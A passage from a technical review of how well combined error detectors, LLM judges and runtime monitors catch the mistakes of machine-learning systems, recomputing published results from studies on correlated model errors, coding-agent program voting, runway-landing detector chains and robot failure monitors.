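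Models also share errors when their output is open-ended. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) examined five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, which sometimes wrote code that called for software packages that do not exist. All five invented the same 104 package names. This count cannot be converted into a correlation, but it shows that a model asked to confirm another's suggestion may make the same mistake. Looking the name up in the package registry, as the researchers did, avoids this problem.

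### Language models as judges

A language model that marks another model's answers is an error detector, and it tends to accept the mistakes it would make itself. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company. Goel and colleagues tested nine judges on 39 models and found that judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama-3.1-70B did better on the multiple-choice version of the test.

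Engineers often add more judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. Individual models were wrong on 28 to 36 percent of the pairs, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.39.

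Kohli converts this correlation into an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

For nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391, the effective number of independent judges is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a ceiling of this kind for judges whose errors are all equally correlated.

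All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number, found by multiplying their error rates, would have been 0.04 pairs. The judges all gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 29 of those answers were wrong.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, and its best single judge 71.8 percent. On two similar question sets, the panel did 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points worse than its best member. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94 percent on the first set, and attributes only 7 percent of the shortfall to difficulty.

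That last figure is probably too low. Kohli measures difficulty by how much people disagreed about a pair of sentences, and the pairs people disagree about are not necessarily the ones language models get wrong. About half of the mistakes on pairs that every judge got wrong came from answering "contradiction" too readily. The models may all apply that label more loosely than the people did, which would make those pairs hard for every model and easy for most people.

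A panel can be more accurate than any of its members even when it has few effective votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 judges that checks labels for products in online shops. Some of the judges are the same model with a different prompt. The average error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. The panel was worth only about 2.6 votes, but it was more accurate than any single judge. Replacing the related judges with unrelated ones would add little, since 21 judges with a correlation of 0.34 throughout would be worth only 2.7 votes.

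### Programs written by language models

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, used coding agents, which are language models equipped to write, run and correct code, to repeat Knight and Leveson's experiment. They used 23 models in five agent systems and asked for the missile-launch program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. They then ran those 48 programs on one million random inputs.

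The agents did well, and 27 of the programs never failed. But on 429 inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 such inputs expected if failures were independent. Using another programming language often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs of failing programs written in different languages, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Ron and colleagues also took a majority vote within every possible group of three programs. The middle row of the table is calculated from their published counts.

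| | One program | Vote of three |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per million inputs | 387 | 131 |
| Average without the worst program | 173 | 123 |
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |

One program failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of the average in the first column. Without that program, voting reduces the average number of failures by 29 percent instead of 66. Voting is a good defence against a program like that, but so is a longer acceptance test.

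The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs, including the worst one, fail on the same 419 inputs, and that only ten other inputs cause more than one program to fail. A vote of three fails on those 419 inputs if at least two of its members are among the 18, which is true of 31 percent of possible groups. A single program chosen at random has a 37.5 percent chance of being among the 18. Voting therefore removes nearly all the failures that programs make alone but only about a sixth of the shared ones. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, a vote of three would have failed on fewer than one input per million on average.

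Most of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake. The task requires the smallest circle that contains three points, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. The specification states this requirement correctly, but it is easy to implement wrongly, so using a different agent does not remove the difficulty. Ron and colleagues ran each combination of agent, model and language only once, on a single task, so another run could produce a different number of shared failures.

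Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, covered far more tasks. They had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages with three styles of prompt, five times per combination. They discarded the 41 percent of programs that failed any of three basic tests. They ran the rest on ten ordinary tests per problem and about 21 tests of edge cases, such as the largest permitted input.

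For each pair of programs with failures, Nogueira and colleagues compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance, and divided the difference by its standard deviation. If two programs each fail three of ten tests, they would share 0.9 failures on average by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.7. If they fail the same three tests, the score is (3 − 0.9) / 0.7, or 3.

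The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that failures coincide more on difficult inputs, but much of the increase comes from there being more edge cases than ordinary tests. The score equals the correlation multiplied by the square root of one less than the number of tests, so two programs with identical failures score 3 on the ten ordinary tests and about 4.5 on the 21 edge cases. The averages correspond to correlations of roughly 0.7 and 0.8.

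They then simulated majority votes among three and five programs. A program, or a vote, counted as reliable on a problem only if it passed every test. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. (The 0.88 is hard to reconcile with another of their figures, which implies that only about 68 percent of the retained programs passed every test. Averaging by problem instead of by program may explain some of the gap.)

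To judge these gains, Nogueira and colleagues calculated how much of the improvement expected from independent programs the votes achieved:

effectiveness = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability if independent − average reliability of its members)

| Programs in the vote | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
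| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same prompt style | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different prompt styles | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Votes of three and five thus achieved less than half of the gain expected under independence. The calculation assumes that all tests of a problem are equally hard, so even programs with nothing in common would fall short of the full expected gain. Comparing the rows is more informative, because differences in test difficulty affect all of them, and it shows that mixing models helps much more than changing the prompt.

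The choice of models mattered too. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair with the least similar failures, achieved 0.59 of the possible gain with three programs and 0.69 with five. However, GPT-OSS alone had a reliability of 0.98, higher than the 0.97 of the most reliable pair.

The stronger models in this comparison had less similar failures than the weaker ones, the reverse of what Goel and colleagues found with multiple-choice questions. The weaker models' programs often failed because of simple errors that the best models avoided, such as using a method too slow for large inputs. Multiple-choice questions offer only a few ways to be wrong, which may leave less room for strong models to differ. Neither result necessarily holds for error detectors, which perform a different task.

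Different failures can also have the same cause. In one problem that Nogueira and colleagues examined by hand, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of the programs ignored how values were arranged on a grid and used only overall quantities such as the grid's size. A voter could benefit from the different failure patterns on the study's tests and still fail on new inputs where the shared mistake affects every program.

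### A system that accepts what two models agree on

Agreement between models already decides what some working systems accept. Yi (2026), in *Double Triangle Annotation*, built one to transcribe French medical directories printed between 1887 and 1906. Each entry has separate fields for details such as the doctor's name, address and consulting hours. The system processes them in four steps:

1. Two models from different companies read an image of the page.
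2. If they give the same text for a field, the system accepts it. If not, a person settles the difference.
3. A second pair of models does the same work separately, with its own human checker.
4. The system compares the two results, and a final reviewer settles any remaining differences.

The comparison in step 2 is the error detector. As in an escalation cascade, the person sees only the fields it flags, so a field that both models misread in the same way gets no human review. The error can then be caught only if the other pair gives a different answer.

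Yi calls such an accepted mistake a silent error and argues that its probability is at most the product of the two models' error rates. Those rates are 0.087 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.044 for Qwen3-VL, which gives a bound of 0.0038. Yi therefore expects fewer than 1 in 250 accepted fields to be wrong, and probably fewer still, because two models that err independently will rarely write the same wrong text.

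Yi measured the two error rates but assumed that the errors were independent, which multiplying the rates requires. The rates also come from a single page with about 380 fields, and they count wrong words rather than wrong fields. Claude and Qwen disagreed on 18.4 percent of the fields, and at least one of them must be wrong wherever they disagree, so their field error rates must add up to at least 18.4 percent. The word error rates add up to only 13.1 percent, so they cannot be the field error rates. If the field rates were in the same proportion as the word rates, their product would be about 0.8 percent, twice the claimed limit, even if the errors were independent.

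A modest correlation would matter more. With Yi's two rates and a correlation of 0.3, both models would be wrong on 2.1 percent of fields. How many of those errors got through would depend on how often both models made the same misreading, which a faint or broken letter could easily cause.

On the test page, the name Douvillé has an accent that looks like a speck of dirt, and both models in the second pair, Llama and Grok, left it out. The word Taibout is split by a hyphen at the end of a line. Claude and Qwen both read it as "Taitbout", so the system accepted it. Llama made the same mistake, Grok made a different one, and the human checker chose Llama's version. Both errors remained in the final transcription.

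Multiplying the error rates of all four models, as Yi does for the complete system, predicts about 0.014 errors on a page of this size, but two remained. Human lapses contributed to both, and the final reviewer had also been the checker for the second pair. The prediction was unrealistically low because the formula leaves out both human mistakes and shared misreadings.

Yi later used the system to produce 13,595 fields from 60 columns of text and had a person check one accepted field in each column. None of the 60 was wrong. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because a sample of 60 without errors is compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a true error rate of up to about 5 percent. Confirming a rate below 0.4 percent would take about 750 fields without an error. Yi had also removed the columns on which the models agreed least, so the check is little evidence of accuracy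 on poorly printed pages.

The final transcription of the test page still had only 0.3 percent of words wrong, compared with 4.4 percent for the best single model. People corrected many of the mistakes, so this improvement is evidence that the whole system works, but not that the models fail independently. To measure silent errors directly, Yi would need people to transcribe a large sample of accepted fields without seeing the models' answers.

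## Tests of detectors combined in sequence and by vote

Most of the evidence so far comes from pairs of ordinary networks and language models, used as substitutes for pairs of detectors. A few studies have run real detectors together on the errors of one main model. The most useful is Dario and colleagues' runway-landing study (April 2026), because it gives results for each of three detectors alone, for every pair and for all three together.

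### The runway experiment

The main model is a small version of YOLOv5, a standard object-detection network. Dario and colleagues tuned it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, after removing the images taken from outside the landing cone (about a third of the original set). They tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways and kept the images from outside the cone so that every detector would have something to detect.

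The three stages are a rule on the aircraft's position and attitude (the cone rule), a test of four image properties (the image test) and a detector that uses the network's internal values. The first two don't need the network and run before it. The cone rule comes first because Dario and colleagues treat the training data as a region inside the operating conditions, so they check the wider region first. This nesting is partly their own choice. An image from outside the cone can in principle resemble the training data, and they removed the out-of-cone training images partly to rule that out.

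They score every combination by the three measures introduced earlier: safety gain (errors caught), residual hazard (errors missed) and availability cost (false alarms). Each is a share of all the test images.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the network's error rate, here 20.2 percent, apart from rounding. (The network's reported recall of 0.781 implies that it missed the runway on 21.9 percent of images, which should make the error rate at least that high. Different confidence thresholds might explain the gap.)

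The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures.

| Detectors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among rejected images | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2% | 0 | – | 20.2% |
| Cone rule | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% | 19.6% |
| Image test | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% | 18.1% |
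| Cone rule + image test | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 21% | 19.5% |
| Cone rule + internal values | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 27% | 17.6% |
| Image test + internal values | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 26% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% | 17.7% |

### Do the gains add up?

Dario and colleagues write that the combined gains "nearly match the sum" of the separate ones, and conclude that the three kinds of detector complement each other. If the detectors caught entirely different errors, the chain's safety gain would be

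4.6 + 4.1 + 4.0 = 12.7 percent of images

If they failed independently, each would let through its usual share of the errors, and the gain would be

20.2 × (1 − 15.6/20.2 × 16.1/20.2 × 16.2/20.2) = 20.2 × (1 − 0.494) = 10.2 percent

The measured gain is 9.7 percent, about three quarters of the sum of the detectors' individual gains and slightly less than independent detectors would achieve. The chain caught about 215 of the network's 447 misclassified images. It would have caught 226 if the detectors had been independent, and 281 if no two detectors had caught the same error.

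The pairs follow the same pattern. The number of errors that both detectors catch is the sum of their separate gains minus their combined gain.

| Pair | Errors both catch | If independent | If disjunct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone rule and image test | 29 | 21 | 0 |
| Cone rule and internal values | 27 | 20 | 0 |
| Image test and internal values | 22 | 18 | 0 |

Every pair of detectors overlaps slightly more than chance would predict. The chain's total is 11 images below the figure expected under independence. If each image counted as separate evidence, the total would typically vary by about 5 images by chance, so this shortfall would suggest a slight positive dependence. But the images come from only 79 runways, and images of the same runway look alike, so the real uncertainty is larger. The results are compatible with independence and rule out disjunct detection.

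Independence is also a small achievement here, because a detector that rejected images at random would be independent of every other detector, and two of these three do little better than chance. About 20 percent of all the images are errors, compared with 22 percent of those the cone rule rejects and 21 percent of those the image test rejects. Only the internal-values detector clearly picks out errors, which make up 38 percent of the images it rejects.

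Together, the three detectors reject 40.8 percent of the images. Rejecting that many at random would catch errors on 8.2 percent of images, so the chain beats random rejection by only 1.5 percentage points.

The image test does worst by this standard. Adding it to the other two detectors rejects a further 13.1 percent of images, and 17.6 percent of those are errors. The error rate among the images the other two accept is also 17.6 percent, so on this test set, rejecting the same number of them at random would have worked as well.

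### The cost in false alarms

The full chain wrongly rejects 31.1 percent of all images, or 39 percent of the network's correct outputs. Its false alarms equal 83 percent of the sum of the individual detectors' false alarms, while its gains equal 76 percent of the sum of their gains. With only the cone rule and the internal-values detector, the landing system could use the network's output on 72 percent of the images, and 17.6 percent of those outputs would be wrong. Adding the third detector would reduce the usable share to 59 percent, of which 17.7 percent would be wrong.

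Some of these false alarms come from the choice of test set. The cone rule rejected a fifth of the images, and it is meant to reject images from outside the cone even when the network is right. An aircraft on a normal approach should stay inside the cone, so in service the rule would raise fewer false alarms and catch fewer errors.

The image test rejected 19 percent of the test images, which is harder to justify. Dario and colleagues give a 1 percent cut-off as an example. Applied at both ends of four properties, it should reject at most 8 percent of images that resemble the training data. Either the new runways look different from those in the training data, or the cut-offs used were stricter than the example. Dario and colleagues consider the availability too low for a safety-critical system.

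The table covers every combination, so it can also be used to calculate the result of a majority vote, which was not run. The share of images that at least two of the three detectors reject is the sum of the three pair figures minus twice the figure for all three combined. For errors this is 7.4 + 7.4 + 7.1 − 2 × 9.7, or 2.5 percent of images, and for correct outputs it is 5.8 percent. A majority vote would therefore catch only about an eighth of the errors, which is consistent with the theory that voting works poorly when the detectors are weak. The internal-values detector alone catches a fifth, with only slightly more false alarms.

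### Corrupted images

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues damaged the test images in five ways (brightness, defocus blur, frosted blur, fog and noise), each at three strengths. They left out the cone rule because the damage does not change the aircraft's position. Each cell below gives the safety gain, then the availability cost.

| Damage | Network wrong | Image test | Internal values | Both |
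|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong noise | 81.6% | 81.6% / 18.4% | 4.7% / 8.5% | 81.6% / 18.4% |
| Medium defocus blur | 42.1% | 42.1% / 57.9% | 9.4% / 11.6% | 42.1% / 57.9% |
| Light fog | 24.2% | 8.9% / 31.1% | 5.0% / 7.6% | 11.5% / 35.1% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 6.0% / 13.4% | 6.2% / 10.8% | 11.2% / 21.4% |

The image test catches every error under strong noise, but only because it rejects every image. It rejects every image in five of the fifteen conditions. Rejecting everything is sensible when the network is wrong on four images in five, but less sensible under medium defocus blur, where the network was still right on more than half. Dario and colleagues accept these rejections because they expect such damage to be rare.

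Under medium frosted blur, the image test shows the opposite weakness. The network's error rate nearly doubles, but the test catches errors on only 6.0 percent of images, apparently because the blur leaves the four measured properties within their usual range. The network gets only 31 percent of the rejected images wrong, compared with 38.6 percent of all the images, so the test does worse than random rejection. The test can recognise some kinds of damage, but it helps little in predicting which images with the same kind of damage the network will get wrong.

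Under strong noise, the internal-values detector rejects 46 percent of the network's correct outputs but only 6 percent of its errors. Dario and colleagues attribute its weakness on damaged images to its dependence on the network, but there may be a simpler reason: the detector examines the values behind each box the network draws, so if noise hides the runway and the network draws no box, there is probably nothing to examine. This would matter on clean images too, because the network's precision and recall imply that it draws no box on roughly half of its errors.

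These results are a reason to include both the image test and the internal-values detector. Dario and colleagues take the results as a reason to run the image test first, but with fixed thresholds the order does not change which images the chain accepts.

The damaged images provide a second check on how the gains combine. In seven conditions, the image test left errors on at least 4 percent of images, so the internal-values detector could still improve the result. In all seven, the pair's gain is within about 0.6 percentage points of the gain predicted for independent detectors. Under strong frosted blur, for example, the separate gains sum to 36.7 percent, the predicted gain is 30.8 percent, and the measured gain is 30.6 percent.

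### Two monitors for a robot

Detectors aimed at different kinds of failure should overlap less. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) built two such detectors for robots controlled by a generative policy, a network that proposes a short sequence of movements and revises it every few steps. They divide the policy's failures into erratic behaviour, where the robot keeps changing its plan, and steady behaviour that doesn't accomplish the task, such as putting a blanket in the wrong place.

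The consistency test checks for erratic behaviour. Successive plans overlap in time, so the test measures how much each new plan differs from the previous one over the shared steps, adds up these differences during the run, and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. Agia and colleagues set the threshold so that 95 percent of a set of successful runs stayed below it. To detect the other kind of failure, a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) receives a video of the run and a description of the task, and judges whether the robot is failing. An alarm from either monitor stops the robot, so the rule is a union, as in a filter chain.

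Each cell gives the share of failed runs caught and the share of successful runs wrongly stopped.

| Task | Consistency test | Vision-language model | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box (simulated, erratic failures) | 99% / 6% | 77% / 9% | 100% / 13% |
| Covering an object (simulated, steady failures) | 12% / 7% | 85% / 7% | 88% / 11% |
| Pushing a chair (real robot) | 80% / 10% | 90% / 0% | 100% / 10% |

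The union catches 1, 3 and 10 percentage points more failures than the better monitor in each test, but it also wrongly stops 7, 4 and 10 percentage points more successful runs. Overall accuracy falls in both simulated tests and stays at 95 percent on the real robot.

These gains are smaller than the 18 percent that Agia and colleagues give in their summary, but they understate the union's value. The better monitor varies from test to test, and an engineer can't know in advance which kind of failure the robot will meet. The consistency test caught nearly every failure with the box and almost none with the blanket, while the union did well on both.

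The percentages for the task of covering an object are consistent with 34 failed runs, of which the consistency test caught 4, the vision-language model caught 29, and the two together caught 30. These counts imply that both monitors caught 3 of the same failures, close to the average of 3.4 expected if they were independent. Had they caught entirely different failures, as might be expected because they were designed for different kinds, they would have caught 33 together.

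The real-robot test had only ten failures, too few to show whether the two monitors miss failures independently. One monitor missed two and the other missed one. Even if those misses were random, there would be an 80 percent chance that the monitors had none in common.

*Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (Liu, Dass and colleagues, 2023) puts two robot monitors in sequence. The system predicts the robot's next few steps and checks whether they would lead to an unfamiliar state. If not, a classifier trained on earlier human interventions estimates whether they would lead to failure. If either check finds a problem, the system calls a person to watch the robot. In two simulated tasks, the two checks together did better than either alone, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the checks' complementary roles. However, the comparison measures how often the robot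 completed its task with human help, which could rise because the checks catch different failures or because they call a person more often. It therefore cannot establish how much the two checks overlap.

### A vote among three prompts

Agia and colleagues also tested a real majority vote. In the object-covering task, their vision-language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raised too many false alarms, so they asked it about each run with three different prompts and took the majority answer. One prompt contained only the instructions, another added a video of a successful run, and the third added pictures of the finished task. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, which fit 34 failed and 44 successful runs.

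| Prompt | Failures caught, of 34 | False alarms, of 44 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 27 | 7 |
| With a successful video | 32 | 10 |
| With pictures of the goal | 26 | 3 |
| Majority of the three | 29 | 3 |
| Majority, if independent | 31.7 | 2.5 |

The vote raised as few false alarms as the prompt with the fewest, and caught three more failures than that prompt. It caught three fewer failures than the prompt that caught the most, but raised seven fewer false alarms. The vote did well because each voter was already fairly accurate. It still caught failures in about three fewer runs than independent voters would have, which is unsurprising when all three votes come from the same model, although a difference that small could be chance.

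### Requiring two detectors to agree

In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) chose the opposite rule for a similar kind of robot controller. Their system predicts a failure only if the scores from both of its detectors are too high. One detector measures how unfamiliar the robot's recent observations are. The other has the controller propose many possible movements for the same situation and measures how scattered they are.

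Their reason is that either warning can occur without a failure. A robot can often cope with an unfamiliar scene, and its proposals may scatter briefly during a successful run because the people who demonstrated the task did it in different ways. They argue that a real failure tends to produce both warnings for some time. Römer and colleagues report that the system predicted failures more accurately and earlier than existing methods in five simulated and real environments.

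The box-closing results of Agia and colleagues support the worry about unfamiliar scenes. When the boxes had unfamiliar sizes, three detectors that compare the robot's observations with those from earlier successful runs each flagged every success as well as every failure. A union, which stops the robot when any of its detectors raises an alarm, would have stopped every run with these boxes if it included even one of the three.

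Requiring agreement combines verdicts as an escalation cascade does, so it suits detectors that respond to the same failures for different reasons.

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) compares the two combination rules on GPT-2 small, an early language model. The model must complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary. One monitor reads a learned feature, a pattern in the network's internal values that becomes strong when a particular name is the recipient. The other is a handwritten rule that picks the name mentioned only once.

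| Monitor | Cases caught | False alarms, familiar sentences | False alarms, new content | False alarms, new wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned feature | 100% | 1% | 3% | 4% |
| Handwritten rule | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both must agree | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either is enough | 100% | 1% | 3% | 4% |

Munigety concludes that requiring agreement is strictly better than either monitor alone. The table doesn't support this, because the handwritten rule does equally well on its own. Agreement removes the learned feature's false alarms, but so would removing the learned feature. Munigety also describes the feature's false alarms as uncorrelated with the rule's failures, but the rule had no failures here with which they could correlate. (It was written for the same sentence patterns as the test.)

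The monitors in this test also identify which name is the recipient, whether or not the language model is wrong. GPT-2 answered correctly on every sentence sampled in Munigety's initial check, so the experiment provides little evidence about catching a main model's errors.

A second analysis assumes a 5 percent failure rate for the handwritten rule and sets the cost of a missed error at $50 and a false alarm at $0.42. Errors make up 2 percent of cases. The learned feature alone is now cheapest, at about $9 per 1,000 cases. Requiring the detectors to agree catches at most 94 percent of errors, so missed errors alone would cost at least $60 per 1,000 cases (0.02 × 0.06 × $50 × 1,000).

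Munigety writes that agreement becomes preferable when misses are much worse than false alarms. The cost formula implies the reverse, since requiring agreement reduces false alarms but increases misses. Munigety is right, though, that in general a union helps when the monitors miss different cases, and agreement helps when they raise different false alarms.

### Merging two detectors into one

Both rules change misses and false alarms together, which makes it hard to tell a better detector from a stricter one. In *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem by adjusting every detector to accept 90 percent of the main model's correct outputs on familiar images. Every detector therefore has a false alarm rate of about 10 percent, so any gain in coverage is a real improvement.

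One merged detector combines two designs that read a network's internal values. The Gaussian monitor sets a typical range for each unit in a layer and raises an alarm if too many units fall outside their ranges. Because it checks each unit separately, it accepts a combination of values that never occurred in training as long as each value is normal by itself. The box monitor, the kind used in the runway system, draws a box around each cluster of training values. The boxes capture combinations, but one outlier can stretch a box. The merged detector first clusters the values and then finds the typical ranges within each cluster.

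The table gives the share of misclassified images caught, for small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB).

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian monitor, original version | 10.8% | 41.1% |
| Gaussian monitor, same layer as the merged detector | 5.2% | 21.7% |
| Merged detector | 21.7% | 49.9% |

The merged detector gains 11 and 9 percentage points over the better Gaussian monitor with no intended increase in false alarms. Part of this gain may come from the choice of layer, because the original version uses a different one. Hashemi and colleagues did not run the box monitor in this comparison, relying on an earlier finding that the Gaussian monitor does at least as well.

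Another existing kind of detector did even better on the photographs. It fits one distribution to all the units together, so it accounts for combinations of their values. It caught 24.2 percent of the misclassified images without clusters, but only 16.2 percent with three clusters. The merged detector's improvement therefore seems to come from using information about combinations of values, which a good single detector can also use. Because merging produces one detector with a single output, the experiment gives no evidence on whether the two original monitors miss different errors.

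### Choosing a rule and measuring the overlap

A union makes sense when a miss is much more harmful than a false alarm and each detector catches errors that the others miss. In the runway figures, adding the internal-values detector to the other two adds 1.6 false alarms for each extra error caught, while adding the image test to the other two adds 4.7. An airline might accept either rate to avoid a wrong position on landing. But random rejection also adds 4.7 false alarms per error at that point, so the higher rate is worth accepting only if no better detector is available.

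Requiring detectors to agree makes sense when each one catches nearly all the errors and they raise false alarms for different reasons. None of the runway detectors comes close to catching that many. Errors occurred on 20.2 percent of images, and requiring any two detectors to agree would catch errors on at most 1.3 percent of images. A majority vote is a compromise between requiring every detector to agree and accepting an alarm from any one of them, and the three prompts were accurate enough for it to work.

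Separate catch rates cannot show which case applies, because they don't measure how much the detectors overlap. Researchers need to run all the detectors on the same cases and count each pattern of verdicts, separately for the main model's errors and its correct outputs. Three detectors produce eight possible patterns, so sixteen counts are enough to calculate the result of every chain and vote, at least for that main model and those thresholds. The table that Dario and colleagues published for every combination contains the same information, apart from rounding, so readers can use it to check their claim about additive gains.

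To show disjunct detection, the number of errors that two detectors both catch must be clearly below what chance would produce. Two independent detectors that each catch 20 percent of errors would both catch 4 percent of them, so 74 errors are enough for a 95 percent chance of at least one shared catch. A study that found no shared catches among that many errors would have fair evidence that the detectors catch different ones.

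## Tests of whether a detector's coverage can be predicted

The overlap counts from the runway study describe one main model on one set of images. The designer of a filter chain has to choose the detectors before seeing the cases the system will face in use. To pick a second detector that catches what the first one misses, the designer must predict which errors each will catch.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

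A detector's name is not enough to predict which errors it will catch. "Out-of-distribution" describes an input, and the main model may get such an input right or wrong. The names therefore don't establish that an out-of-distribution detector and a confidence threshold are a disjunct pair, in which the first should catch errors on unfamiliar inputs and the second should catch errors on familiar ones.

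*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) examines the two mismatches between unfamiliarity and error, when the main model handles an unfamiliar input correctly and when it gets a familiar one wrong.

They illustrate this with a network that classifies small photographs. It correctly classifies 93.7 percent of the original images, and 80.4, 55.2 and 37.9 percent at three increasing levels of brightness. Suppose a perfect out-of-distribution detector receives 10,000 original images and 10,000 brightened ones, and rejects exactly the brightened ones. The counts below are calculated from the published accuracies.

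| Brightness factor | Errors on original images (missed) | Errors on brightened images (caught) | Coverage | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 630 | 1,960 | 76% | 8,040 |
| 3 | 630 | 4,480 | 88% | 5,520 |
| 4 | 630 | 6,210 | 91% | 3,790 |

Coverage also depends on how common unfamiliar images are. If only one image in a hundred were brightened by a factor of 3, the same perfect detector would catch about 7 percent of the errors, because nearly all of them would occur on ordinary images.

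Guérin and colleagues tested this on a larger scale. They used three image collections as familiar data, paired each with nine unfamiliar sets, and tested two network designs, for a total of 54 scenarios. Three of the unfamiliar sets had new kinds of object, three had brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three had adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to fool the network. A perfect out-of-distribution detector typically missed more than 7 percent of all errors even with new objects, which the network cannot classify correctly, and it missed more when the images were altered or attacked.

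They then compared six real detectors, first by how well they recognised unfamiliar inputs and then by how well they recognised errors. The rankings differed. The box monitor, the kind used in the runway system, clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it did not stand out in the same way on unfamiliar inputs. A designer who chose from the first ranking could easily pick the wrong detector. (The other five detectors need a threshold, and Guérin and colleagues gave each its best one, which engineers could not do without knowing the right answers.)

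Engineers normally fit the box monitor to all training images, including the few that the network misclassifies. Leaving out the misclassified images raised average coverage from 75 to 77 percent, while the share of rejections that were real errors stayed at 68 percent.

*Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites three more recent studies in which methods optimised for unfamiliar inputs were generally worse at detecting failures. The confidence threshold that would supposedly complement such a method is unreliable too. In *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019) ranked images by a network's confidence and found errors even among the highest-ranked. A confidence threshold and an out-of-distribution detector can both accept a confident mistake on an ordinary image.

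### When the main model changes

Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, tested something close to the assumption that a detector's measured performance will stay much the same after the main model is trained further. They trained four image classifiers for 200 epochs (passes through the training data), saved each network every ten epochs, and ran three detectors on each saved version. The unfamiliar images were everyday photographs from Tiny ImageNet, photographs of house numbers, and random noise.

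The detectors were scored by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random unfamiliar image a higher anomaly score than a random familiar one. Guessing scores 50 percent and perfect separation 100 percent. On Tiny ImageNet, AUROC rose roughly in line with the network's accuracy. But among versions of the network whose accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, AUROC varied by up to 10 percent on Tiny ImageNet and 20 percent on house numbers. Nothing in the training results indicated which version would be easier to supervise. Poor settings might explain some of the variation for two of the detectors, but the third, a plain confidence score, has no settings and also varied.

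Part of the variation comes from differences between the four network designs. With the most accurate version of each network, the confidence score's AUROC ranged from 89 to 95 percent on house numbers and from 33 to 99 percent on noise. The network that scored 33 percent was usually more confident about noise than about real photographs.

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) removed this complication in *One Model, Many Behaviors* by using one design throughout. They tested 21 detectors on eight sets of unfamiliar images, using 56 versions of the ResNet-50 network trained in different ways on the same photographs. Detection improved with accuracy up to 76 percent, the level of the standard training method, and then declined slightly as newer methods raised accuracy further. A more accurate main model therefore does not guarantee that its detector works better.

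Both studies scored the recognition of unfamiliar inputs, so neither shows how the coverage of errors changed.

### A safety monitor for a controller that keeps learning

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, measured coverage directly in a driving simulator. A neural network (the controller) drove a car through a city, while a separate safety monitor tracked obstacles with a laser scanner and braked if a collision seemed imminent. The monitor contained no machine learning and stayed the same throughout.

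Terrosi and colleagues saved the controller at five stages of training, C1 to C5, and tested each version on the same 2,400 trips, split equally among four levels of traffic. They recorded each trip without the monitor. If it ended in a crash, they replayed it and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds. Coverage was the share of crashes that the monitor prevented. The table gives the results for the lightest traffic, and its fourth column is calculated from the second and third.

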